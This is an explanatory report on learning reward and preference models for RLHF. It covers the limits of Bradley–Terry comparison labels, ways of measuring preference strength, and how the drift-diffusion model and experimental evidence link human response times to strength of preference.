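# Learning reward and preference models from human choices and response times

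## Comparison labels and what they leave out

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores an AI system's outputs to predict which ones people prefer. Developers fit it to comparisons in which a person, the rater, sees two outputs and picks one. They usually record only the choice. A small body of research, drawing on psychology and economics, also uses the response time, measured from when the options appear to when the answer is recorded. People tend to answer faster when they much prefer one option to the other, so response times may provide information about the strength of a preference that the choice alone does not. How much information they provide depends on what one assumes about how people decide.

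### From picks to a reward

Reward models matter mostly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF, in the form that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, into three steps. First, the system produces outputs, such as two answers to the same prompt, and raters choose between them. Second, the developer fits a reward model to the choices. Third, the developer trains the system to produce outputs that score well, using the reward model in place of the raters.

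The second step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater picks A over B, and $r$ is the reward. With equal rewards the rater picks each option half the time. A difference of 1 brings the better option to 73%, a difference of 2 to 88%. Only differences count, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities where they were. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded picks become as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of

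$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

over all the pairs. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

In the third step, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write it, the developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the system's output, $\pi$ the system in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its starting version. The second term is a penalty for drifting too far from the start. The first term is an average of rewards, and an average depends on how large the rewards are. The raters only ever supplied an order. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the system on the comparisons directly, but they keep the Bradley–Terry assumption and so they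 have the same gap.

### Direction without size

For a single pair with one label, the loss above keeps falling as the reward difference grows, and it has no minimum at any finite value. The label alone is as compatible with a difference of 50 as with a difference of 1. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, a method for learning strength from side signals, explain why reward differences don't grow without limit in real reward models. A neural network is a fairly smooth function, so similar texts get similar scores, and a narrow win in one place constrains the scores in another. In their simulations, a plain Bradley–Terry model recovered some of the true reward differences from choices alone. Comparison data therefore carries some information about strength, but that information is indirect and depends on the network generalising in the right way. *Bayesian Preference Learning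 for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists the drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of these models.

More labels on the same pair help, up to a point. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the formula can run backwards and return a difference of about 1. The trouble starts when nearly everyone agrees, because the curve flattens out:

| Reward difference | Probability of picking the better option | Labels needed, on average, to see one dissent | Information per label (even pair = 1) |
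|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 8 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 149 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 0.0002 |

With a true difference of 5, a hundred labels are unanimous about half the time, and a unanimous result puts no upper limit on the estimate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop that shows customers one product at a time, to buy or skip. Most customers skip most products, and the shop learns almost nothing about which skipped products they nearly bought.

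Saturation also makes predictions about other pairs fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, imagine a dataset in which raters prefer A to C with probability 0.99 and C to B with probability 0.02. Two training runs on this data end up with 0.9801 and 0.9999 for the first pair. Both are within about a percentage point of the data, and an accuracy test would not separate them. In rewards, though, they amount to differences of 3.9 and 9.2. For A against B, which no rater compared, the first model predicts a coin flip and the second predicts A with probability 0.995. (The paper prints 0.96, but its own formula gives the higher figure.)

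### Why the size matters

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a drug dose. The assistant can answer from memory, which is correct 95% of the time and dangerously wrong 5% of the time, or refer the user to a pharmacist, which is safe but mildly annoying. Raters will prefer a correct answer to the referral, and the referral to a dangerous answer. Let the referral have a reward of 0 and the correct answer a reward of 1. If the dangerous answer is worth −10, answering from memory has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the assistant should answer. If it is worth −100, the expected reward is −4.05, so the assistant should refer the user. The two options are equally good when it is worth −19. Both −10 and −100 give the same ranking of the three outcomes, and by the table above, no realistic number of labels would be enough to distinguish them.

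Comparisons can also produce the wrong ranking. Casper and colleagues describe a rater who always values actions of type A at 1. The same rater values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when the rater overlooks their merit. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B is worth 4 on average.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) generalizes this sort of example by proving that no algorithm that sees only the order of responses can always select the model a developer would most prefer. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, with the first model better on one and the second better on the other. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. They produce identical datasets, so any algorithm selects the same model for both, and that model is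 the wrong choice for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum also point out a problem with Bradley–Terry. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would each win close to 100% of comparisons, so even unlimited labels would show only that raters consistently prefer both corrections, not how much each one matters.

Training gives a further reason to measure the strength of human preferences. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the system is likely to produce. I would not rely too heavily on this result, because in their experiments a reward model with wider gaps between scores sometimes trained a system better than the true reward did.

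### Ways of getting at strength

One obvious remedy is to ask raters how much better the preferred response is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an open dataset in which three to five independent raters judged each sample, marking one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The designer still has to assign numbers to these grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme that uses an AI model as the grader and sets the three grades at 1, 3 and 10. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces its grades equally by default. "Much better" is worth ten times "slightly better" under the first convention and three times under the second, and the raters' answers give no way to tell which is right.

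The answers are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants judged 75 pairs a second time after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly", so stated strength does carry some information, though the sample is small. When Kaufmann and colleagues added stated strength to reward-model training on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, the score on an outside benchmark rose by 0.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

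Sliders and numerical ratings allow finer answers than comparisons, but Casper and colleagues note that they take more mental effort, that raters calibrate them differently, and that the order of presentation biases the ratings. Another option is to ask which of two preferences is stronger, as *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) does with an AI annotator. This avoids numerical ratings, but each question involves four outputs instead of two.

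The best case for asking comes from Whitfill and Slocum, who had five raters state how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The raters reported, anecdotally, that this took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one test, raters also said which of two whole models they preferred, when the models differed on just three prompts. Training on the stated amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for DPO on the plain choices. Results from a full-size training run were more mixed. The two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, but the payment-based one did better on the pairs that raters valued highly and worse on matters of style. The raters did not actually pay, so the amounts are only self-reports.

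Repeating the same comparison can measure the strength of a preference without a rating scale, because under the Bradley–Terry model the share of times annotators pick each option determines the difference in reward. But repetition multiplies the labeling cost of each pair, and it fails when annotators pick the same option nearly every time. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real preference datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair.

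It is more practical to pool labels from several raters on the same pair. On MultiPref, which has four annotations per comparison, Kaufmann and colleagues gained 3.0 points on the same benchmark by treating agreement among the four as a sign of strength, a much larger gain than stated strength gave. But four annotations cost four times as much as one, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports vendor rates of $28 to $90 an hour. Agreement also mixes how strongly each person feels with how much people differ from one another.

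### Response time as a by-product

All of these methods require extra input from each rater, or more raters. Implicit feedback is information people reveal simply by answering, such as where they look, what they reread and how long they take. Response time is the simplest kind. The interface already has the two timestamps needed to measure it, one for when the options appeared and one for the click, so recording it takes no effort from the rater. In the shop example, if a customer skips one product instantly and hesitates before skipping another, the hesitation may be the only sign that the two decisions differed.

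Most developers discard response times, or at least do not publish them. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that response times are "not yet logged in standard preference-learning datasets" for language models. MultiPref is an exception, although Kaufmann and colleagues got no benefit from its response times, possibly because they included time raters spent filling in categories and justifications. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked the mouse movements of 300 people as they uncovered and read blurred text, with three people on each of 1,000 pairs. Longer reading times were associated with lower agreement between raters, roughly as expected if close calls take longer.

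Data that is easy to record is not always useful, however. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) logged what 32 trained annotators inspected, in what order and for how long, over 4,200 judgments. They gave a language model examples of one annotator's past judgments and had it predict that person's next ones. Adding the logs often made the predictions worse, while adding the annotators' spoken explanations helped most. The logs covered much more than response time, though, and the experiment gave them to the model without any theory of what they meant.

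Inferring a reward difference from a response time requires an assumption about how the rater decides. The usual one is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and builds up faster when the reward difference is larger. Li and colleagues use a simple version whose choice probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form. Someone who already accepts Bradley–Terry can therefore keep the same model of choices, but must also accept an assumption about response times.

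*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model given only a new rater's binary choices as examples cannot, in general, adapt to that rater's rewards. Adding response times removes this obstacle, but the proof assumes a drift-diffusion process with the same fixed threshold for every rater, which means all raters are equally cautious.

Whitfill and Slocum's two corrections suggest how the assumption that quick answers mean strong preferences could go wrong. A careful reader notices a spelling mistake at once but may take a minute to find a wrong dose. The assumption would then make the spelling mistake appear more serious than the wrong dose.

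## The drift-diffusion model of a choice

In the drift-diffusion model (DDM), the same accumulation of noisy evidence produces both the choice and the response time, so under this model, one can infer a reward difference from a response time.

### A walk between two boundaries

The review *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) simulates a simple version of the process, a walk in whole steps that starts at 10 on a track from 0 to 20. Each step goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. The walk ends when it reaches 20, which stands for one answer, or 0, which stands for the other. By the standard formulas for such walks, 98% end at the top, and the average walk takes 48 steps. Lowering the chance of an upward step to 0.55, which represents weaker evidence, makes the answers slower and less consistent, with an average of 76 steps and only 88% of walks ending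 at the top.

The length of the track also affects how long the walk takes and where it ends. If the chance of an upward step is still 0.55 but the track is 12 steps long and the walk starts in the middle, the average walk takes only 32 steps, and 77% of walks end at the top. A shorter track represents a rater who settles for less evidence, and so answers sooner and picks the worse option more often.

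The DDM is what this walk becomes when the steps are tiny and very frequent. In the version that *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* sets out, a choice between A and B goes as follows:

1. The options appear, and the rater spends a non-decision time $t_{\text{nd}}$ perceiving and reading them. No evidence accumulates yet.
2. Evidence then starts at zero and moves according to $E(\tau) = v\tau + B(\tau)$. The first term is a steady push. The second is Brownian motion, a continuous random wobble with no tendency up or down, whose variance after time $\tau$ equals $\tau$.
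3. The process stops the first time the evidence reaches $+a$ or $-a$. At $+a$ the rater picks A, and at $-a$ the rater picks B. The time this takes is the decision time $T$.
4. The interface records the response time, $t_{\text{nd}} + T$.

The drift $v$ is the reward difference $r(A) - r(B)$. Its sign gives the direction of the preference and its size gives the strength. The boundary $a$ is the amount of evidence the rater requires. Ratcliff and McKoon also count the time spent making the response, such as clicking, as non-decision time.

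Multiplying the drift, boundary and noise by the same positive number leaves every choice and response time unchanged, so researchers fix one of the three by convention. This report fixes the noise so that its variance grows by 1 per unit of time. Conventions differ between papers, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a paper on fitting the DDM, uses the same noise but puts the boundaries at 0 and $a$, so its $a$ is the whole distance between them and twice the $a$ used here. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* puts the boundaries at $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}$.

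### From memory tests to preferences

The model descends from the work of the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s worked out how to test a hypothesis by taking observations one at a time and stopping as soon as they were decisive. Psychologists adopted the idea around 1960 as a theory of response times. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, trace its development from there through random-walk models to Roger Ratcliff's continuous-time version of 1978. Ratcliff's paper was about memory retrieval, and the *Annotated diffusion model papers list* on his university site calls it the original diffusion model paper. In a typical memory experiment, people study a list of words and then judge whether a test word was on it. The drift represents how well the test word matches memory, so a word studied three times has a higher drift than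 a word studied once.

Perception experiments followed the same pattern. People watch a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and say whether the general motion is left or right. The drift is higher when more of the dots move together.

Economists and neuroscientists later applied the model to questions with no correct answer, such as which of two snacks a person would rather eat. *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which each option sends a signal whose drift is its utility, which machine learning calls reward. The drift of the decision is the difference between the two utilities. Drifts must therefore add up across pairs of options, which was not required in the memory and dot experiments. If the drift is 1 for A over B and 2 for B over C, it must be 3 for A over C.

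Moving from dots to snacks also removes a check on the model. In a dot experiment, the researcher sets the strength of the motion and can see whether the drift changes with it. Snacks have no such outside measure of value, so experimenters usually had people rate every food before the choices began. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) estimate utilities from choices and response times without these ratings. Reward learning has to do the same, since the rewards are what the developer wants to find out. The data can therefore test the assumed link between reward and drift only indirectly.

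Ratcliff and McKoon advise using the model only for decisions with a single stage and a mean response time below about 1 to 1.5 seconds, which excludes reasoning tasks. Comparing two long chatbot answers is far from meeting these conditions, though picking the nicer of two images may come close.

### The EZ-diffusion formulas

Even in this simple form, the full distribution of decision times has no short formula. In 2007 psychologists proposed the EZ-diffusion model, which settles for a few summary quantities. It keeps the drift, the boundary and the non-decision time the same every time a rater faces a given pair, and it starts the evidence exactly halfway between the boundaries. Write $c = 1$ if the rater picks A and $c = -1$ if the rater picks B. Then

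$$P(c = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[c] = \tanh(av), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

with $\mathbb{E}[T] = a^2$ when $v = 0$. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from $-1$ to $1$.

The first formula follows from a symmetry. Every path of evidence that ends at $+a$ has a mirror image that ends at $-a$ after the same time. With drift $v$, the original path is $e^{2av}$ times as probable as its mirror image, whatever its shape or duration. The odds of picking A are therefore $e^{2av}$ to 1, which gives the probability above. The mean choice is that probability minus its complement.

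We can find the mean time from the mean evidence at the moment of stopping. The noise averages to zero, so the mean evidence is the drift multiplied by the mean time, $v\,\mathbb{E}[T]$. It is also $a\,\mathbb{E}[c]$, because the evidence stops only at $+a$ or $-a$. Setting the two equal gives $\mathbb{E}[T] = (a/v)\tanh(av)$. As $v$ shrinks towards zero, $\tanh(av)$ approaches $av$ and the mean time approaches $a^2$.

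A developer who throws the times away is left with the first formula, which is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(2a\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with all rewards multiplied by $2a$. The two models match exactly when $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) fixes $a = 1$, so a drift of 0.5 in its units corresponds to a Bradley–Terry reward difference of 1.

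With $a = 1$, the formulas give these values:

| Drift $v$ | Probability of picking the better option | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Standard deviation of decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The last two probabilities barely differ. A rater with a drift of 3 picks the worse option once in 404 comparisons, and a rater with a drift of 4 once in 2,982, so it would take hundreds or thousands of labels on the same pair to distinguish them by their choices. Their mean times still differ by a quarter. When the preference is strong, $\tanh(av)$ is close to 1, so the mean time is approximately $a/v$ and falls in inverse proportion to the drift, while the chance of picking the worse option falls exponentially.

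When preferences are weak, choices are more informative about the drift than response times are. Raising the drift from 0 to 0.5 increases the choice probability from 0.5 to 0.73, which is easy to detect, but reduces the mean response time only from 1 to 0.92.

A single response time gives little information about the drift at any of these strengths. The spread in the last column, calculated from the variance formula in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, falls from about four fifths of the mean in the first row to about half in the last. At a drift of 3, one answer can easily take 0.2 or 0.5. The average of 25 answers has a standard error of about 0.04, and the mean times at drifts of 3 and 4 differ by 0.08, so a few dozen timed answers are enough to begin telling the two drifts apart. This assumes that the model is right and that the boundary and non-decision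 time are known.

### What the boundary does

If the drift is 1 and the rater becomes more careful, raising $a$ from 1 to 2, the probability of picking the better option rises from 0.88 to 0.98 and the mean decision time from 0.76 to 1.93. The mean time increases by the largest factor when the options are close in value. It quadruples for two equally good options, from 1 to 4, but only doubles for a drift of 4, from 0.25 to 0.5.

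The choice probability depends on $a$ and $v$ only through their product. A careful rater with a mild preference ($a = 2$, $v = 1$) and a hastier rater with a stronger one ($a = 1$, $v = 2$) both pick the better option 98.2% of the time, so their choices alone can't distinguish them, however many are collected. Their response times can, because the careful rater takes 1.93 time units on average and the hasty one 0.48.

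Mean response time alone does not determine the drift $v$ and the boundary $a$ either. A completely indifferent rater with a boundary of 0.69 also has a mean time of 0.48. Choices and times together determine both, because the share of picks fixes the product $av$ and the mean time then fixes $a$. The model can match any share of picks and mean time for a single pair, so a perfect fit to those two numbers is no evidence that the model is true. Evidence has to come from the spread of the times or from whether the fits to different pairs are consistent with each other.

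Laboratory experiments give some reason to treat drift and boundary as separate. Ratcliff and McKoon ran the dot task with instructions that stressed either speed or accuracy, and a change in the boundary alone could explain the effect. When they varied how many dots moved together, a change in the drift alone was enough. Lowering the drift slows the slowest answers about four times as much as the fastest, while widening the boundaries slows the slowest only about twice as much as the fastest. In principle, the shape of a rater's response time distribution can therefore help to show whether slow answers come from weak preferences or from caution, though that takes many answers under similar conditions.

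### Choice and time are independent

With a fixed drift and boundary, the choice and the decision time are statistically independent. This follows from the mirror-image argument, because each path to $+a$ is $e^{2av}$ times as probable as its mirror image at $-a$, however long the path is. Knowing that an answer took a long time therefore doesn't change the odds of A against B. For a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1, about 12% of answers go to the worse option, and their mean decision time is 0.76, the same as for the other answers.

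In the model, slow and quick answers are equally reliable because two effects cancel out. A rater who takes longer has seen more evidence, but the evidence for a quick answer must have been unusually clear.

The distribution of response times depends on the size of the drift but not on its sign. Response times therefore indicate how strong a preference is, but not its direction, which has to come from the choice. Because choice and response time are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Some methods for estimating rewards rely on this equality.

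In the simple model, fast and slow answers are equally accurate only when they come from one rater judging one pair. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) shows that when decisions are pooled and their drifts are normally distributed around zero, slow answers are less accurate, even with a constant boundary. Quick answers come mostly from pairs with a large drift, where nearly every pick goes the same way, and slow answers come mostly from close calls. A preference dataset with one label per pair pools decisions in this way, so a link between speed and consistency in the dataset is compatible with the simple model.

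Many laboratory experiments find the same link even for repeated decisions on the same problem, where the simple model rules it out. Most variants of the DDM were developed to account for this link.

### Starting points and drifts that vary

Ratcliff and McKoon let the drift, the starting point and the non-decision time vary from one trial to the next, which gives the "full" diffusion model. It has seven parameters: a mean and a spread for each of these three, plus the distance between the boundaries (*Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors*, 2023). Varying the drift makes wrong answers slower than right ones, because they happen mostly when the drift is low. Wrong answers become faster when the starting point varies, because they happen mostly when the evidence starts close to the wrong boundary.

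A fixed but off-centre starting point represents a bias towards one option. If the evidence starts a fifth of the way from the centre to the left-hand option's boundary, an indifferent rater picks that option 60% of the time, and fitting the EZ-diffusion formulas would give a small preference that does not exist. The full model can account for such effects, but it is slow to fit and needs a lot of data. In his lecture slides *Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, Strzalecki (2023) objects that the extra randomness seems "really ad-hoc", since it improves the fit without explaining why a decision-maker would behave that way.

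### Race models

A DDM keeps a single running balance between two options, so there is no obvious way to add a third. In a race model, each option has its own accumulator and boundary, and the rater picks whichever option reaches its boundary first. The same rules work for any number of options, which would suit a rater who picks the best of several answers. However, the formulas change, and the model no longer matches Bradley–Terry exactly. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan compared a race model with the DDM on people's choices between payments at different dates, and the DDM predicted new choices better. They tested only one version of the race model, on a task with two options, which is the kind of task the DDM is designed for.

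### Boundaries that fall

Another family of models keeps the single balance and the rest of the process but lets the boundary shrink over time, so a rater who has been thinking for a while settles for less evidence. *Time will tell* (2018) defines these "collapsing" boundaries as a continuous function $b(t)$ that decreases steadily towards zero.

The odds of a correct answer at time $t$ are now $e^{2vb(t)}$ for a positive drift. If the drift is 1 and the boundary falls from 1 to 0.5, the earliest answers are right 88% of the time and the latest only 73%. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki prove that accuracy falls over time exactly when the boundary falls, and stays constant exactly when the boundary is constant. With a falling boundary, choice and response time are therefore no longer independent. The overall choice probability also no longer follows the Bradley–Terry model, because it is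 an average of logistic curves, one for each stopping time.

Whether a constant or a falling boundary is more plausible depends partly on what the rater is trying to do. The same paper treats a decision as an optimal stopping problem. A person does not know how good the two options are and receives noisy signals about both. Each second of thought lowers their utility by a fixed amount, so they have to decide when more thought is no longer worth that loss.

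If the person knows in advance how far apart the options are, and is unsure only about which is better, the best policy is a constant boundary. This is Wald's original problem. When the evidence is still balanced after a long time, such a person concludes that the signals so far were noise, and carries on as if starting afresh. If the person doesn't know the size of the gap, balanced evidence means something else. The options are probably about equally good, and further thought would be a waste. The best boundary then falls to zero. With independent bell-curve beliefs about the two options, and after enough time has passed, it is close to

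$$\bar b(t) = \frac{1}{2c\,(1/\sigma_0^2 + t/\alpha^2)}$$

where $c$ is the cost of time (and no longer the choice), $\sigma_0^2$ the variance of the person's initial beliefs about each option, and $\alpha$ the noise in the signals.

People spend longest on choices between nearly equal options because they don't yet know that the options are close. Someone who knew that two options were equally good would toss a coin immediately. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki expect a person to take longer over two houses than over two lunches, even if the difference in utility is the same, because houses vary more in how good they are and so the person starts out more uncertain. A developer who used the same boundary for both choices would conclude that the preference between the houses was weaker.

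The constant boundary in the EZ-diffusion model is optimal for a rater who already knows the size of the reward difference. This assumption is hard to defend in reward learning, where the size varies from pair to pair and is what the developer is trying to learn. Strzalecki makes the same point about experiments that vary the strength of a stimulus, where no theorem shows a constant boundary to be optimal either.

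Two points weaken this objection. First, when time is very costly, the best boundary is nearly constant even for someone unsure of the gap, and a paid rater with a long queue of comparisons may be in roughly this position. Second, if the cost of time can change in any way during a decision, every boundary is optimal for some pattern of costs. Optimality alone therefore cannot exclude a constant boundary, and the shape has to be estimated from data.

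Strzalecki notes that harder choices take longer on average under every boundary of this kind, provided the boundary is the same for each pair. A rater with a falling boundary would still be slower on harder choices, but using the formula $(a/v)\tanh(av)$ to convert that rater's times into reward differences would give the wrong values.

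## Evidence that faster choices mean stronger preferences

The drift-diffusion model predicts that people take longer to choose between options that are close in value, whether the boundary is constant or falling. Experiments mostly confirm this for decisions that take a few seconds. But the correlation is useful for reward learning only if response times improve predictions of choices the rater has not yet made, or help to recover how much the rater values each option. Fewer studies have tested whether they do either.

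### Slower answers near indifference

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, analysed several sets of quick decisions about money. Thirty-nine people each chose 276 times between a sure amount and a coin-flip gamble, and another 61 people each made 30 such choices. Forty-one people each chose 216 times between 25 dollars now and a larger sum later, with three seconds to answer each time. Thirty people each chose 120 times between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, with up to ten seconds per choice.

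To measure strength of preference, Konovalov and Krajbich fitted a single number to each person's choices, without using response times. In choices between money now and money later, the number is a discount rate $k$, and a payment of $x$ dollars in $D$ days is worth $x/(1+kD)$ dollars today. Each question has a rate at which its two options are worth the same. For 25 dollars today against 40 dollars in 30 days, that rate is 0.02. (The paper prints 0.0125, but its formula gives 0.02.) The further a person's rate is from the question's, the stronger the preference should be. In every task, people answered most slowly near indifference and faster further from it, with t-statistics between −4.4 and −9.9.

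In two of the tasks, people answered every question twice, so response times can be compared with consistency without fitting a preference. Gamble decisions that people later reversed took 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.40 seconds for decisions they repeated. For choices between money now and money later, the times were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. Even after correcting for the fitted strength of preference, slow decisions were more likely to be reversed. In the simple model with a fixed drift, the time taken for one answer doesn't help predict the next choice. But the fitted strengths are only approximate, so a slow answer may reveal a close call that they don't capture, which is information a developer would want. Konovalov and Krajbich also mention explanations that are less useful to a developer, such as a starting point biased towards the option a person usually picks.

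The link also appears outside decisions about money, but less reliably when participants are unsupervised. Wang and Zaman ran polls in which people chose between two famous mathematicians, films, musicians or places. Supervised students took about two seconds to choose between Gauss and l'Hôpital, and 89% picked Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, which split them 41% to 59%. Across all pairs, the correlation between how evenly people split and how long they took was 0.84 for 42 students and 0.55 for 164 unsupervised online workers. (A table in the same paper gives 0.74 and 0.35.) These correlations are high partly because each pair's time is an average over many people, which removes most of the noise in single answers.

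The gap between the two groups matters more for reward learning, since many paid raters also work online and unsupervised. The online workers answered faster than the students (2.11 seconds versus 3.18), and their choices split more evenly. Wang and Zaman attribute this to lower engagement. A method that assumed the same boundary for everyone would wrongly infer strong preferences from some of these fast answers.

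In *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, Hellmann and Pachur gathered a much larger collection of data, with 199,157 choices by 1,388 people from 14 public datasets on gambles. The link between stronger preferences and faster answers varied considerably across the datasets. Konovalov and Krajbich's consistent results may therefore depend on the particular gambles and displays they used.

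### When everyone gives the same answer

Response times should be most useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice. Konovalov and Krajbich tested this with the first gamble offered to all 61 people in one experiment, an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Forty-four refused it. The faster they refused, the more loss-averse they were across all 30 choices (rank correlation 0.43). Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was about the same size (0.41), but with so few people it could be due to chance (p = 0.1).

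They then took the questions with the most lopsided answers from the other experiments and kept only the people who had given the popular answer, so the choices on these questions could not distinguish those people. Each person's median response time over a handful of these questions correlated with the preference fitted to all of that person's choices at 0.50 for gambles, 0.59 for money now or later, and 0.50 and 0.84 for two kinds of concern about fairness. Each correlation is based on only 19 to 26 people.

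These tests rank different people on the same question, while a reward model mostly has to rank different questions for the same rater. Ranking people is arguably harder, because some people are slow whatever the question.

### Preferences from times without choices

Response times from several related decisions can show which option a person prefers, even though the time from a single decision can't. Suppose two people each take five seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks, and nobody records their answers. When the later payment rises to $50, one person takes six seconds and the other takes four. If only strength of preference affects their times, the change made the decision harder for the first person, who must have been leaning towards the money today, and easier for the second, who must have been leaning towards waiting.

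Konovalov and Krajbich applied this reasoning to their data in two ways. First, they fitted a DDM to the response times alone, with the same boundary and non-decision time for everyone. Second, they used a cruder method: they took the slowest tenth of a person's answers, found the preference that would make the person indifferent between the options in each of those questions, and averaged the results. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with the preference fitted to the same person's choices.

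| Preference | People tested | DDM fitted to times | Slowest tenth of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to losses | 39 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Impatience for money | 41 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Dislike of having more than the other person | 30 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Dislike of having less than the other person | 30 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The cruder method did better in every comparison. The slowest answers hold most of the usable information, because they occur almost only when people are nearly indifferent, while quick answers can occur at any strength of preference. Fitting a separate boundary and non-decision time to each person improved three of the four DDM correlations. But the fit failed for 16 of 39 people in the task where they chose between money now and money later, and the correlation for dislike of having less fell to 0.09.

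An earlier result looks stronger. In a 2008 working paper, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues estimated discount rates from response times alone and found them nearly identical to the rates they estimated from choices. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that this work estimated the preferences of groups, though, and averaging over a group removes much of the noise that makes individual estimates hard. (The next section covers a newer reanalysis of choices between payments at different dates.)

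All of these studies compare the estimate from response times with another estimate from the same person's choices. Agreement shows that times and choices reflect a common preference, but neither estimate is checked against independent evidence. The method also requires changing an option by a known amount, such as raising a payment from 40 to 50 dollars. In reward learning, nobody can make a chatbot's answer better by a known amount, so a developer would still need the choice to tell which answer the rater preferred.

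### People who watch other people decide

In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can make this inference themselves. Sixteen "dictators" chose between ways of dividing points with another person. Forty-six observers then watched 12 decisions by each dictator and estimated the dictator's ideal division. The observers always saw the two options and, depending on the dictator, also saw the choices, the response times, both or neither.

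When observers saw neither the dictators' choices nor their response times, their final estimates had no significant correlation with the dictators' true preferences (0.13), and they relied mostly on their own preferences. The correlation was 0.41 when they saw only response times and 0.84 when they saw only choices. It was also 0.84 when they saw both, although Bavard and colleagues had expected the combination to do best.

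The response times contained more information than the observers extracted. A DDM fitted only to the dictators' response times over the complete task gave preference estimates that correlated at 0.83 with those from their choices. An ideal statistical observer would also have learned more than the human observers did from the same 12 times.

Adding response times to the choices brought no gain, but twelve choices between varied divisions are already enough to locate a person's ideal division fairly well. Response times have more room to help in a preference dataset with one label per pair and very different pairs. The observers also had to predict four new decisions by each dictator, and seeing the times did not significantly change their accuracy.

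### Predicting new choices

Statistical models have done better than human observers on this test. *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times and a model of the decision process* (Clithero, 2018) compared a DDM fitted to choices and times with a logistic model fitted to choices alone. The DDM predicted new choices better in both experiments and could also predict how long those choices would take.

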